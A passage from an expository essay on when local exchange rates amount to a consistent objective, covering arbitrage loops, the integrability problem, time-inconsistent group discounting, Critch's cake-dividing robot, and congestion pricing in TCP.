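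*Arbitrage*, by Dybvig and Ross, states that a financial market has no opportunities for exploitation exactly when there exists "some hypothetical agent" who prefers more to less and has a best option. Real traders may be quite unlike this agent, so the fact that nobody can exploit a trader may not mean that the trader has a scale of value. A market of a million people can have consistent prices even if none of them values things at those prices.

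### Three fair rates that make an unfair loop

Alice's rates conflict because she trades the same two fruits on different terms. With three goods, an agent can have a single rate for every pair and still be exploited. Suppose Nadia runs a university laboratory. She values a GPU-hour (an hour's use of a chip suited to heavy computation) at either $50 or two staff-hours, and a staff-hour at $30. A dealer buys a GPU-hour from her for $50, sells her two staff-hours for $60, and then takes them back in exchange for a GPU-hour. Nadia ends up with the same GPU-hours and staff-hours as before, but $10 less.

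Multiplying the exchange rates around a loop reveals whether it can be exploited. Suppose Nadia trades a GPU-hour for 50 dollars, each dollar for 1/30 of a staff-hour, and each staff-hour for half a GPU-hour. The product is 50 × 1/30 × 1/2, or about 0.83, so she loses a sixth of the GPU time she started with. In the opposite direction, the product is 1.2, so she gains a fifth. Pairwise rates come from a single price list exactly when they multiply to one around every loop.

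Ellerman (1990) calls this the Cournot-Kirchhoff theorem in *An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization*. The economist Augustin Cournot stated the condition for exchange rates in 1838, and the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff found in 1847 that voltages around a circuit obey a similar law. The resemblance is closest in logarithms, because the logarithms of the rates around a loop must add up to zero (Meister, 2026, *Carathéodory, Finite Resources and the Geometry of Arbitrage*).

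If the rates come from a price list, each rate is a ratio of two prices, so the prices cancel around any loop and the rates multiply to one. Conversely, if the rates around every loop multiply to one, we can build a price list by choosing dollars as the unit and pricing each good through any chain of trades from it to dollars. Every chain gives the same price, because two chains that gave different prices would together form a loop whose rates didn't multiply to one. This assumes that the agent will trade in either direction at the same rate and that trading is free.

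The condition is harder to meet when there are more goods. If an agent has ten goods and one of them is dollars, the dollar prices of the other nine determine all 45 pairwise rates. Someone who sets the 45 rates separately has to make 36 of them agree with the other nine. The theorem doesn't show which rate is wrong. Nadia could make her rates consistent by raising her value for a GPU-hour to $60, lowering her value for a staff-hour to $25, or treating a GPU-hour as worth only one and two-thirds staff-hours.

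Ellerman also connects loops with the shadow prices from Robert's budget. He shows that the standard conditions for a best plan under constraints are equivalent to the absence of profitable loops in a market where the Lagrange multipliers are the prices. If Robert's two wards had different marginal returns, he could make a profitable trade by moving part of his budget from the ward with the lower return to the one with the higher return.

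### Asking for a margin on every trade

Nadia can also protect herself without correcting any of her rates, by trading only when she gets at least 10 per cent more than her rate requires. She would then ask $55 for a GPU-hour, pay at most $27.27 for a staff-hour, and give at most 1.82 staff-hours for a GPU-hour. If the dealer tries the same loop, he pays her $55 and gets back only $49.59 for the 1.82 staff-hours, so he loses $5.41. Without the margins, the loop multiplied his money by 1.2, but the three margins together divide that by 1.1³, or about 1.33. A margin of 6.3 per cent on each trade would have been just enough to remove his profit.

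At a single list of prices, for example $54 for a GPU-hour and $28 for a staff-hour, none of the trades Nadia will now accept is a loss. Such a list exists even though the rates she quotes still contradict one another. More generally, a 10 per cent margin protects an agent against every loop exactly when some price list agrees with each of its rates to within a factor of 1.1. An agent can therefore be quite inconsistent without being exploitable, as long as each rate is only slightly off.

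The margin makes Nadia refuse some good trades. If someone offers her $54 for a GPU-hour worth exactly $50 to her, she turns down a gain of $4. A wider margin protects her against worse inconsistencies but makes her refuse more good trades.

Nau and McCardle allow for such gaps. Their agents can set a selling price higher than their buying price, and the theorem requires only that some consistent set of prices fit between the two. Besides caution, a gap can come from incomplete preferences, which may leave an agent with no exact rate to quote.

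### Rates that depend on what the agent has

So far each rate has been a fixed number. Ingrid's rates changed with the pages and words she already had, although they all came from a single formula. Alice's rates may work the same way. Suppose she ranks her holdings by multiplying the number of apples by the number of oranges. When she has *a* apples and *o* oranges, she values a small additional amount of orange at *a*/*o* apples per orange.

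She starts with eight apples and one orange. At that point she values an orange at eight apples, so she buys two for four apples each. That leaves her with no apples and three oranges. An orange is now worth nothing to her, so she trades one for two apples. With two of each fruit, she values an orange at one apple, so she sells one for three apples. She has followed her own rate at every step, and all her rates come from one unchanging objective.

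She wrongly applies a local rate to a trade large enough to change that rate. Her score falls from 8 to 0 when she gives up all her apples, and recovers only to 5. If she had bought oranges a little at a time at four apples each, she would have stopped after giving two apples for half an orange, with a score of 9.

With three goods, trading in small steps may not protect Nadia from being exploited. Suppose she has *x* units of compute and *y* staff-hours. She values a unit of compute at 1 + *y* dollars, because compute is more useful when she has people to work with it, and she always values a staff-hour at $1. She starts with one unit of compute and no staff-hours, and the dealer leads her through the four steps below.

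| Step | Compute afterwards | Staff-hours afterwards | Dollars, if a staff-hour is worth 1 | Dollars, if a staff-hour is worth 1 + *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the compute | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Buy a staff-hour | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Buy the compute back | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Sell the staff-hour | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Total | | | −1 | 0 |

She loses $1, although every trade was fair at her rate at the time. Her price for compute stays the same while she buys or sells it, so she did not overlook a change of rate in the middle of a trade, as Alice did. The dealer could pay her 20 cents extra on each of the four trades, so that each looked like an improvement to her, and still finish 20 cents ahead and be able to start again.

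Nadia has noticed that staff make compute more useful, but has missed that compute also makes staff more useful. If she values a staff-hour at 1 + *x* dollars, she gets $2 for it at the end and loses nothing, as the last column shows. Her rates then come from one objective, *x* + *y* + *xy* plus her dollars. They still change with what she holds, but no one can exploit them by trading in a loop.

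Margins protect her less here than they did when her rates were fixed. If the dealer trades *a* units of compute and *b* staff-hours instead of one of each, she loses *ab* dollars, so a loop with a tenth of a unit of each costs her only a cent. The loss grows with the square of the loop's size, while the extra money from her margins grows only in proportion to it. With a 10 per cent margin, she is safe from loops of up to about 0.42 units of each good, but she still loses about 53 cents on a full unit of each.

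### The integrability problem

Economists call the question of when local rates add up to a single objective the *integrability problem*. Let *c* be the dollar value of a unit of compute and *s* that of a staff-hour, and suppose that neither depends on how many dollars Nadia has. Her rates come from one objective exactly when

∂*c*/∂*y* = ∂*s*/∂*x*.

The left side is how much one more staff-hour raises the value of compute, and the right side is how much one more unit of compute raises the value of a staff-hour. In the losing example the two sides are 1 and 0, and after the correction both are 1. On a small loop in the dealer's direction, Nadia loses about *ab* times the difference between the two sides (left minus right). If that difference is negative, the dealer makes money by running the loop in reverse.

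If her values also depend on her dollars *z*, the condition becomes

∂*c*/∂*y* − *s* ∂*c*/∂*z* = ∂*s*/∂*x* − *c* ∂*s*/∂*z*.

The extra terms account for what she pays when she buys something. Buying one staff-hour must change the value of a unit of compute by as much as buying one unit of compute changes the value of a staff-hour.

The simpler condition also holds when *c* depends only on the amount of compute and *s* only on the number of staff-hours, because both sides are then zero. One manager could set *c* and another could set *s*, each looking only at their own stock, and no dealer could exploit the two together. A single objective would fit their trades even if neither manager had thought of it. They would have to consult each other only if the value of one resource depended on the amount of the other.

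*The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) traces the problem to an older theory of trade. Before the 1870s, economists assumed that the subjective value a consumer attaches to each good depends on what he has now, so he has only local rates of exchange between goods. He trades as long as his rates differ from the market's, his values change as he trades, and he stops when the rates match. Jevons, Menger and Walras then introduced the assumption that he maximises utility, and Hosoya asks what this added to the older theory.

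Part of the answer is that his rates must not lead him in a circle. Hosoya calls this condition Ville's axiom, after the author who introduced it in 1946. It rules out any path that returns to its starting point if every small step is an improvement at the consumer's rates at that step. Hurwicz and Richter (1979) showed in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory* that the axiom is equivalent to the symmetry condition. They valued this result because the symmetry condition, unlike Ville's axiom, has no obvious behavioural meaning.

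Economists took a long time to agree that they needed the condition. It appears in Antonelli's monograph of 1886. Pareto addressed the problem in 1906, and after the mathematician Volterra criticised his treatment, he tried to build a theory of the consumer without the condition, which he thought had to do with the order in which people consume things. In 1950 Paul Samuelson called a consumer who violates the condition "easily cheated". Such a consumer can be indifferent between one bundle of goods and a second, between the second and a third, and between the third and a smaller version of the first. Someone can then take goods from him by offering these exchanges in turn, without ever making an offer he dislikes.

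According to Hosoya, any reasonably smooth exchange rates pass the test when there are only two goods. An indifference curve runs through every combination of the two, and a path that always moves to higher curves can't return to its start. With three or more goods, rates that pass are extremely rare in a mathematical sense, because there are rates that fail arbitrarily close to any that pass. With ten goods, rates must satisfy 36 equalities at every level of holdings, the same number as for fixed rates.

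The condition is less demanding in practice than its rarity may suggest. An agent whose rates miss it slightly loses only a little on each loop, and a small margin will protect the agent unless the loop is large. The rarity is also a reason to start from an objective and derive the rates from it, because rates derived this way satisfy the condition automatically.

An agent that avoids circles can still choose badly. Hosoya gives the example of a consumer who values each of two goods in proportion to how much of it he already has. Suppose he has $2 and both goods cost $1. His rates match the market's when he buys one of each, so by the older theory he stops there. But the objective behind his rates is half the sum of the squares of the two amounts, and buying one of each is the worst way to spend his $2. Ruling out this case requires a further condition, similar to the diminishing returns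 on Robert's wards.

### Does anyone have to go round the loop?

An agent with conflicting rates might see the loop coming. Suppose Nadia is back to her fixed rates and knows that the dealer will later offer her a GPU-hour for two staff-hours. When he offers her the staff-hours for $60, she can work out that she would be paying $60 to get back a GPU-hour she has just sold for $50. If she refuses, she keeps the $50 and loses nothing. But she has then turned down staff-hours at $30 each, which is supposed to be her own rate. As long as she expects the swap, her behaviour fits a price list with a GPU-hour at $50 and a staff-hour at $25 or less.

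Foresight protects Nadia by leading her to refuse some trades that her exchange rates favor. This weakens the argument for making those rates consistent in advance, since she can wait until an offer makes the conflict matter. But she has to predict which offers are coming, and with many goods there are very many possible loops to watch for.

Alice could do less calculation by remembering what she has held and refusing any trade that would leave her with less of some fruit, and no more of any other, than she had at an earlier point. She would then turn down the last three apples and stop at two apples and two oranges. Nobody could use her trades to take fruit from her for nothing. She might still waste some, though. If the other trader had been willing to split the first deal, she could have had four apples and two oranges.

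Perhaps nobody will ever offer Nadia the loop, since a dealer would have to know her rates, deal in all three goods and keep coming back. Nau and McCardle think that people who look for such opportunities put pressure on others to trade consistently, so optimising behaviour should be most apparent in markets where many people look for them. By the same reasoning, we should expect less consistency where nobody profits from a mistake, as when Ingrid trades off her thesis against her Portuguese.

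However, an agent can lose even when nobody is exploiting it. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. The drivers earn their fares, but nobody gains the hours the passenger loses. An organisation can make a similar loss without anyone planning it. If one office in Nadia's laboratory sells spare GPU-hours for $50 each, another hires staff at $30 an hour, and a third gives a neighbouring laboratory two staff-hours for each GPU-hour it needs, the laboratory loses $10 each time it sells a GPU-hour and replaces it, because the two staff-hours cost $60.

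Hosoya shows that an agent's own search for something better can go in circles too. His consumer doesn't know his whole objective, if he has one, and can judge only whether a small change from his present position would be an improvement. When both of Hosoya's conditions hold, any such search that continues without drifting towards running out of some good settles where the consumer's rates match the market's. When Ville's axiom fails, at least one way of searching goes round for ever, although the consumer judges every step to be an improvement. Other ways may still succeed. Whether an agent with inconsistent local rates goes in circles may therefore depend on how it looks for improvements.

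All these replies concern how often an agent goes round a loop, which affects the total loss as much as the size of the inconsistency does. If Nadia meets the dealer once a year, her rates cost her $10 a year, and she might reasonably decide that working out better ones would take more than $10 worth of her time.

### What counts as a loss?

Yudkowsky also imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Offered a mushroom slice, he pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then switches for free to onions and back to mushrooms, which leaves him with the slice he started with and a penny less.

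Without the penny, it would be hard to say what he had lost. He has changed toppings three times, liked each change, and ended up with the topping he started with. Someone who enjoyed changing his order might do the same on purpose, and we could describe him with a utility function that depends on the whole sequence of changes. Almost any behaviour maximises some function of this kind, so showing that he made a mistake requires a loss that matters whichever pizza he ends up with.

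Money suits the argument because a trader would rather have more of it than less, all else equal, and because sums of money add up, so that three gains of a penny cancel a loss of three pence. Nau and McCardle acknowledge that they rely on money, which they call an "indispensable yardstick" for attaching numbers to beliefs and values, and they assume that prices add up, at least for small trades. Time can serve the same purpose, as in the taxi example, and so to some extent can compute. Resources help with many subgoals, so an agent that pursues almost anything has a reason to want more of them.

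The argument is weaker for things that don't behave like money. A researcher who spends a year moving between three projects and ends up back at the first may have the same unfinished draft, but she knows more than she did, so she has not returned to her starting point. A person who trades a friend's trust for some advantage usually can't reverse the trade at the same rate, or at all. Showing a loss in such cases requires showing that the agent is back where it began but has less of something it wants.

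An inconsistent agent may also have no settled view that the loss is bad. Nadia regards each of her three trades as fair. If fair trades leave her no worse off, then by her own rates she should be indifferent between having the $10 and not. The dealer can repeat the loop as often as he likes, so she should be indifferent to losing any amount. Similarly, in Ellerman's mathematics, when the rates around some loop don't multiply to one, the only prices that fit all the rates are zero, as if everything were free. Nadia believes both that the $10 is worth having and that each trade was fair, and the objection is that she could restore consistency by giving up the first belief.

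The objection is right that the loss proves nothing to an agent that is prepared to stop caring about money. But Nadia would have to give up a great deal to do that. Whichever rate she changes to repair the inconsistency, the loop counts as a loss of $10 as long as all three goods keep a positive price. So she can know that the loss is bad before she knows which rate is mistaken. Her rates are probably rough estimates, whereas her preference for $10 over nothing is firm, so she has a reason to revise the rates first. An agent whose rates were firmer than its wish for more money would lack that reason. The people who supplied its money could still object to the loss, because they could have spent the $10 on something they wanted.

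## Partners who renegotiate over time: which changes of rate are safe

Nadia lost money because her rates conflicted with one another, or because they depended on her holdings in the wrong way. Rates can also change because time passes. Suppose Nadia now trades claims on next month's staff-hours for claims on next month's GPU-hours. She values a GPU-hour at three staff-hours every Monday and at two every Friday. The dealer sells her a claim on a GPU-hour on Monday for three staff-hours and buys it back on Friday for two. He gains one staff-hour per claim and can repeat the trade every week. If her rate rose during the week instead, he would buy first and sell later.

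To profit from a change of rate, the dealer needs a good that can be held between trades. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, so Monday's hour and Friday's hour are different goods. Nadia could trade three staff-hours for one and two for the other every week, and nobody could profit from the difference. But a claim on an hour next month is the same good on both days, so the dealer could profit if her rate for it changed between them.

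### When the rate follows the news

Suppose instead that Nadia will learn on Wednesday whether a large experiment is going ahead next month. If it is, a GPU-hour will be worth four staff-hours to her, and if not, two. She thinks both outcomes are equally likely, so she trades at three on Monday. Her rate is certain to change by Friday, but the dealer can't tell in which direction. If he buys a claim on Monday and sells it back on Friday, he is as likely to lose a staff-hour as to gain one.

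Three is the plain average of four and two, which is the right rate only if a staff-hour is worth the same to her in both cases. Suppose a staff-hour is worth $60 if the experiment goes ahead and $30 if it doesn't. Then a GPU-hour is worth either $240 or $60, which averages $150, while a staff-hour averages $45. Her rate on Monday should be 150/45, or three and a third. In general, if news *s* has probability *p*ₛ and leaves her with a rate of *r*ₛ and a staff-hour worth *v*ₛ, then

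today's rate = Σ *p*ₛ*v*ₛ*r*ₛ / Σ *p*ₛ*v*ₛ.

Each possible rate counts in proportion to its probability times the value of a staff-hour in that case, so the rate of four counts twice as much as the rate of two.

If she sticks to three, or any other rate between two and four, the dealer still can't make a sure profit from the claims alone. He can if she also accepts bets on whether the experiment goes ahead. To her, one staff-hour if it goes ahead is worth as much as two if it doesn't. The dealer buys a GPU-hour for three staff-hours on Monday and sells it back on Friday, gaining one staff-hour if the experiment goes ahead and losing one if it doesn't. He then promises her half a staff-hour if it goes ahead, in return for one from her if it doesn't. Overall, he gains half a staff-hour if the experiment goes ahead and breaks even otherwise.

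The condition has to hold again after each change. Suppose Nadia's rate varies with her mood but always drifts back to three. Nobody can predict the next move when the rate is at three, but at four a fall is more likely than a rise, so a dealer who sells to her then and buys back later will gain on average. An unexpected change of taste is safer for her than a passing mood if she has no reason to think the change will fade.

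### A patient partner and an impatient one

A group's rates can change predictably even when its members' tastes stay the same. Suppose Paula and Marco share a house and decide together when to spend money on it. Each unit of spending gives both of them the same enjoyment at the time, but Marco is less patient. Paula's *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that something keeps when delayed by one period, is 0.9, and Marco's is 0.5. They compare plans by adding their two values with equal weights.

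At time 0, the partners can plan to have 10 units at time 1 or 14 units at time 2. The table shows how they score the two options at time 0 and again at time 1.

| Option | At time 0 | At time 1, weights reset to equal | At time 1, original weights carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units at time 1 | 10 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 14 | 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 | 10 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 14 |
| 14 units at time 2 | 14 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 14.84 | 14 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 19.6 | 14 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 14.84 |

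At time 0 they decide to wait for the 14 units. If they give themselves equal weights again at time 1, they change their plan and take the 10. Their individual preferences haven't changed, since Paula prefers the 14 units throughout and Marco prefers the 10. But at time 0 Marco doesn't care much about either option, so he loses only 1.5 by waiting, while Paula gains 2.34. At time 1 he loses 3 by waiting and she gains 2.6.

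The economist R. H. Strotz described reversals of this kind in 1955, and a dealer can exploit them. Suppose Paula and Marco hold a claim to 10 units at time 1. At time 0 the dealer offers to exchange it for a promise of 13.5 units at time 2, and they accept because they score the promise at 14.31 and the claim at 14. At time 1 he offers them 9.5 units immediately to cancel the promise. They accept again because, with equal weights, they now score the 9.5 units at 19 and the promise at 18.9. The dealer pays them out of the 10 units he collected and keeps half a unit, so both partners are worse off than if they had kept their original claim.

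They can prevent this by carrying the original weights forward. At time 0, something two periods away counted for 0.9² to Paula and 0.5² to Marco. At time 1 it is one period away, so it counts for 0.9 and 0.5. To keep the plan's score unchanged, they have to multiply Paula's value by another 0.9 and Marco's by another 0.5. At time *t* their weights are therefore in the ratio 0.9ᵗ to 0.5ᵗ. Paula's share of the weight rises from 50 per cent at time 0 to 64 per cent at time 1, 76 per cent at time 2 and 95 per cent at time 5.

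This change in the weights is completely predictable but harmless, because a dealer trades with the partners at their rates, not their weights. At time 0, the partners value one unit at time 2 as much as 1.06/1.4, or about 0.76, of a unit at time 1. That rate is the same at time 1 if the weights are carried forward, but if the weights are reset, it falls to 0.7, as predictably as Nadia's rate fell between Monday and Friday.

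The same conflict can occur within a single agent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that gets 0.5 from a period of play, which it discounts at 0.5, and 0.3 from a period of work, which it discounts at 0.9. Working for ever scores 3.00, but playing once and then working for ever scores 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. It repeats this calculation each day and so plays for ever, which scores only 1.00. Strictly speaking it wastes nothing, since no other plan would give it more play, but each day it does far worse by its own scoring than if it always worked. If it carries its weights forward instead, then after one period of play it scores starting work at 2.70 and playing once more at 2.68, so it starts work.

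Pitis studies artificial agents that serve several objectives or people. Designers usually reward such an agent for what it does in its present situation, regardless of how it got there. He proves that this can't work in general when the objectives have different discount factors, because the right weights on the objectives depend on the past. The agent doesn't have to remember its whole history, though, since one extra number for each objective is enough to keep track of the weights.

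### Why they can't settle on a discount factor in between

Paula and Marco could avoid ever reversing a plan by agreeing on a discount factor of 0.7 and using it for every decision, but they would then turn down some offers they both want. For example, if someone offers them 4.7 more units at time 0, 14 fewer at time 1 and 10 more at time 2, Paula, with a discount factor of 0.9, gains 4.7 − 12.6 + 8.1 = 0.2. Marco, with a discount factor of 0.5, gains 4.7 − 7 + 2.5 = 0.2. At 0.7, the offer is worth 4.7 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.2, so they would reject it. Marco likes the offer mainly for the early gain and Paula for the late one, but at 0.7 the two gains together don't make up for the loss at time 1.

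Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that every such compromise fails. Their 2011 working paper sets out the assumptions, which concern people who share a single stream of consumption over many periods. Each person discounts at a constant factor and always prefers more consumption to less. The group ranks streams by a smooth collective utility function, and if everyone prefers one stream to another, so does the group. Adding the same first period to the front of two streams must not change their ranking, and the ranking must not depend on periods in which the streams are identical. Under these assumptions, the group must use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members share a discount factor, that member is a dictator, meaning that the group's ranking is the same as his or her own.

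The proof uses offers like the one above. It needs at least three periods, because with only two periods a group could use the average discount factor without ever overruling a unanimous preference.

A weaker unanimity condition allows a compromise. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) requires the group to follow unanimous preferences only between single rewards at single dates, such as 10 units at time 1 and 14 at time 2. Together with consistency over time and one further condition, this requires the group to use a geometric mean of its members' discount factors. For Paula and Marco, weighted equally, that mean is about 0.67. They would never reverse a choice between single rewards, so they would avoid the dealer. But they would still refuse the three-part offer, which wastes some value.

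Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Jackson and Yariv's working paper, three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. With numbers chosen for convenience, they choose between streams of (10, 10, 10), (11, 4, 16) and (12, 4, 13) units. A majority prefers the second stream to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, so a dealer could trade the group back to the stream it started with in a single afternoon.

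### Equal weights every day, or one agreement kept?

Jackson and Yariv conclude that a group that respects unanimity and has no dictator must be inconsistent over time. This seems to contradict the example, since Paula and Marco both count at every date and never reverse a plan if they carry their weights forward. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, explain the discrepancy by separating three properties:

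- *Time consistency*: a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- *Time invariance*: the group ranks future streams in the same way at every date, counting from that date.
- *Stationarity*: at any one date, putting the same first period in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking.

Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's theorem rules out stationarity, so a group can be consistent or invariant but not both. Jackson and Yariv implicitly assume invariance, which for Paula and Marco means going back to equal weights every period. Without that assumption, the group can be consistent, and Millner and Heal's formula for consistency gives Paula her growing share. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá 2016) also finds that a group can be consistent if its weights vary over time.

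Millner and Heal also show that carrying the weights forward is equivalent to keeping them fixed and adding up each person's enjoyment since time 0. The weights change only if the partners measure everything from the present. As when Robert's budget grew, the rates change while the objective stays the same.

An example from Millner and Heal suggests that it may be fair for Marco to lose nearly all his influence. Twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers in ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who resets the weights would then give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, so that they again had equal amounts. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair to Bertha. If Bertha expected it, she would also have less reason to save. On this view, Paula's growing influence is like Bertha's savings, because Marco had his benefits earlier.

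The analogy is less comforting for Marco if he can't spend his share alone. He and Paula consume the same things, so in return for giving up later influence, he gets early spending that suits him better than it otherwise would. If the choice of time 0 was arbitrary, or if they had little to decide in the early periods, he may have received very little in return.

Millner and Heal's other example is a country that discovers oil and lets each generation decide how much to extract. They expect each generation to weigh the views of the people then alive, without keeping its grandparents' weights. This can lead to reversals, but they are harder to call a mistake because no single group makes the plan and then abandons it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* makes a similar allowance for individuals. Inconsistent choices may be unavoidable for someone who changes so much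 over time that no lasting concerns remain. The puzzling case is a person who has lasting concerns and still serves them badly.

Pitis thinks that carrying weights forward for ever gives too much power to whoever chose at time 0, so he proposes that the agent mix the carried-forward weights with fresh ones at each step. He tests this on a version of the work-and-play example in which the agent gradually comes to enjoy playing once every ten periods. If it uses only fresh weights, it plays for the first five periods, and the whole plan scores 2.635 by its original standard. If it carries everything forward, it plays once and then works for ever, scoring 3.200, even though it would by then enjoy an occasional break. With a mixture of 90 per cent carried-forward and 10 per cent fresh weights, it plays once, works for 14 periods and then plays every tenth period. This plan scores 3.105, only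 about 3 per cent less than carrying everything forward.

Paula and Marco can also keep to their plan of waiting for the 14 units without raising Paula's share all the way to 64 per cent at time 1. Any share above 53.6 per cent, about a quarter of the way from an equal split to 64 per cent, is enough. A dealer could still profit by offering them a choice between options closer in value, but he would gain less.

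Other writers accept that groups will reset their weights and ask how they should plan for it. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) studies when a group with different discount rates should stop waiting and collect a payoff, and *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) applies the approach to a company paying dividends to its shareholders. They look for a plan that the group will have no reason to abandon later, as long as it expects to follow the plan from then on. If Paula and Marco know that they will reset their weights, they can see at time 0 that they won't wait for the 14 units, so they will refuse the dealer's first offer and keep their 10 units. Foresight protects them from the dealer, as it protected Nadia, but they can't carry out the plan they thought best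 at time 0 unless they can bind themselves to it.

### What people chose for others in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose on behalf of a group whose members differ in patience. According to the working paper, 60 subjects each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for three group members. Each subject's own earnings depended on another person's choices. Nobody had to wait for money. Instead, the experimenters made up discount factors for the members, calculated what each delayed reward would be worth to each member, and showed the subjects those values.

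In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 whatever the subject chose. The first choice was between 105 units now and 160 units a period later, which gave the two members either 105 each or 32 and 144. The second choice delayed both rewards by one period, changing the payoffs to 21 and 95 or 6 and 130. Someone who adds up the payoffs takes the early reward in the first choice and the late one in the second, and more than a third of the subjects chose this way.

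Over all such pairs, 75 per cent of the subjects were present-biased, meaning that they chose more patiently when both rewards were further away. Only one of the 60 subjects was consistent throughout, and the remaining subjects were biased the opposite way or inconsistent in mixed ways. Just under a third of all the subjects chose as if they only added up the members' payoffs, and the rest also seemed to dislike inequality between the members.

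Millner and Heal object that the experiment tested stationarity, not time consistency, because no subject made a plan and then had a chance to change it after the first period had passed. The objection seems right, since at time 0 Paula and Marco would show the same pattern as the subjects whether they meant to reset their weights later or carry them forward. The experiment is good evidence that people give weight to both patient and impatient members, but it can't show how many of those people a dealer could exploit.

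Millner and Heal discuss a 2014 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that households' spending did not fit a single discount factor with constant weights, but that much of it did fit weights that changed over time. Adams and colleagues took this as a sign of inconsistency. Millner and Heal reply that many of these households may be following one plan that accounts for what each member has already enjoyed.

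### Partners who disagree about the facts

Partners may also need to change their weights because they expect different things to happen. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two people who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. One is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensor, and the other is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Both know they disagree, and neither wants to change their mind.

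If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each owner gets 20. If they instead tell it to give the whole cake to the first owner when the cake looks red and to the second when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that gave the owners equal weights after looking at the cake would never follow this instruction, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. Critch shows that any robot with fixed weights gives at least one owner less than 27, by that owner's own expectations.

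An efficient robot has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they become 90 per cent and 10 per cent. Giving the first owner the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it scores 20. Critch proves that every efficient policy follows this rule for some starting weights, as long as the robot can choose between policies at random before it starts. The randomness makes the set of possible results convex, as the coin toss did for Robert's programmes.

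The rule also satisfies the condition on Nadia's rates. If we average the owners' beliefs using their starting weights, red and green are equally likely. The first owner's weight is then equally likely to become 90 per cent or 10 per cent, so on average it stays at the starting 50 per cent. Each owner expects to gain weight according to their own beliefs, so both agree to the rule. The loser will want to renegotiate once the robot has seen the cake, but if both owners could count on renegotiating, the bet would be worthless and each would again expect 20.

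Critch's result doesn't determine the starting weights, and a robot that serves only one owner can still be efficient. The owners may also have reason to lie about their beliefs. Even if they are honest, the policy is efficient only by their own expectations, and at least one of them must be badly wrong about the sensor. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each owner gets 15 on average from the bet and would have got 20 from half a cake. Pitis says that later work on such bargains produces poor results when the machine knows more than the people it serves, and he suggests trying to bring their beliefs together first. If the owners tested the sensor and came to agree, the robot would have no reason to shift its weights, and with equal weights it would cut the cake in half.

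## Congestion prices on the internet: local rates that serve one objective

The computers that share the internet's capacity can't see all of it, as Robert could see his whole budget, or talk over their plans, as Paula and Marco could. Each one sends data over a path of links, such as cables and radio connections, without knowing who else is using them. If their combined sending rate is too high, packets of data pile up in queues and some get lost. The senders then resend the lost packets, which makes the congestion worse. Tang (2006), in *Heterogeneous Congestion Control Protocols*, reports that in October 1986 congestion cut the speed between two terminals in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

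Engineers responded by adding congestion control to TCP, the rules that many computers follow to send data reliably. A sender speeds up while its packets get through and slows down when they go missing. Later work showed that simple rules of this kind can bring a whole network to the sending rates that best serve a single objective, with each sender and link using only local information (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, *Rate control in communication networks*, 1998; Low and Lapsley, *Optimization Flow Control—I*, 1999). These results are probably the strongest case for local rates.

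### How the prices work

A *flow* is a stream of data from one computer to another. Low and Lapsley give each flow a utility function, which attaches a value to each speed, and the objective is the sum of the flows' utilities. Each link charges a price per unit of speed. The network repeats these steps:

1. Each link adds up the speeds of the flows that cross it and subtracts its capacity.
2. It multiplies the result by a small fixed number, called the step size, and adds that to its price. An overloaded link therefore raises its price and an underused one lowers it, though never below zero.
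3. Each flow receives the sum of the prices on its path.
4. Each flow chooses the speed at which its utility, minus its speed times the path price, is greatest.

Suppose two links each have capacity 1. A long flow crosses both, and each link also carries one short flow. If a flow's utility is the natural logarithm of its speed, its best speed in step 4 is 1 divided by its path price. The table starts with a price of 1 on each link and uses a step size of 0.5.

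| Price of each link | Long flow's speed | Each short flow's speed | Load on each link | Ceiling on total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −1.69 |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | −1.86 |
| 1.35 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.11 | −1.89 |
| 1.41 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.07 | −1.90 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −1.91 |

The prices settle at 1.5, where the long flow gets 1/3 and the short flows get 2/3 each. The long flow gets less because it uses capacity on both links. If it slowed down by 0.01, it would lose about 0.03 of utility, and the short flows would gain about 0.015 each.

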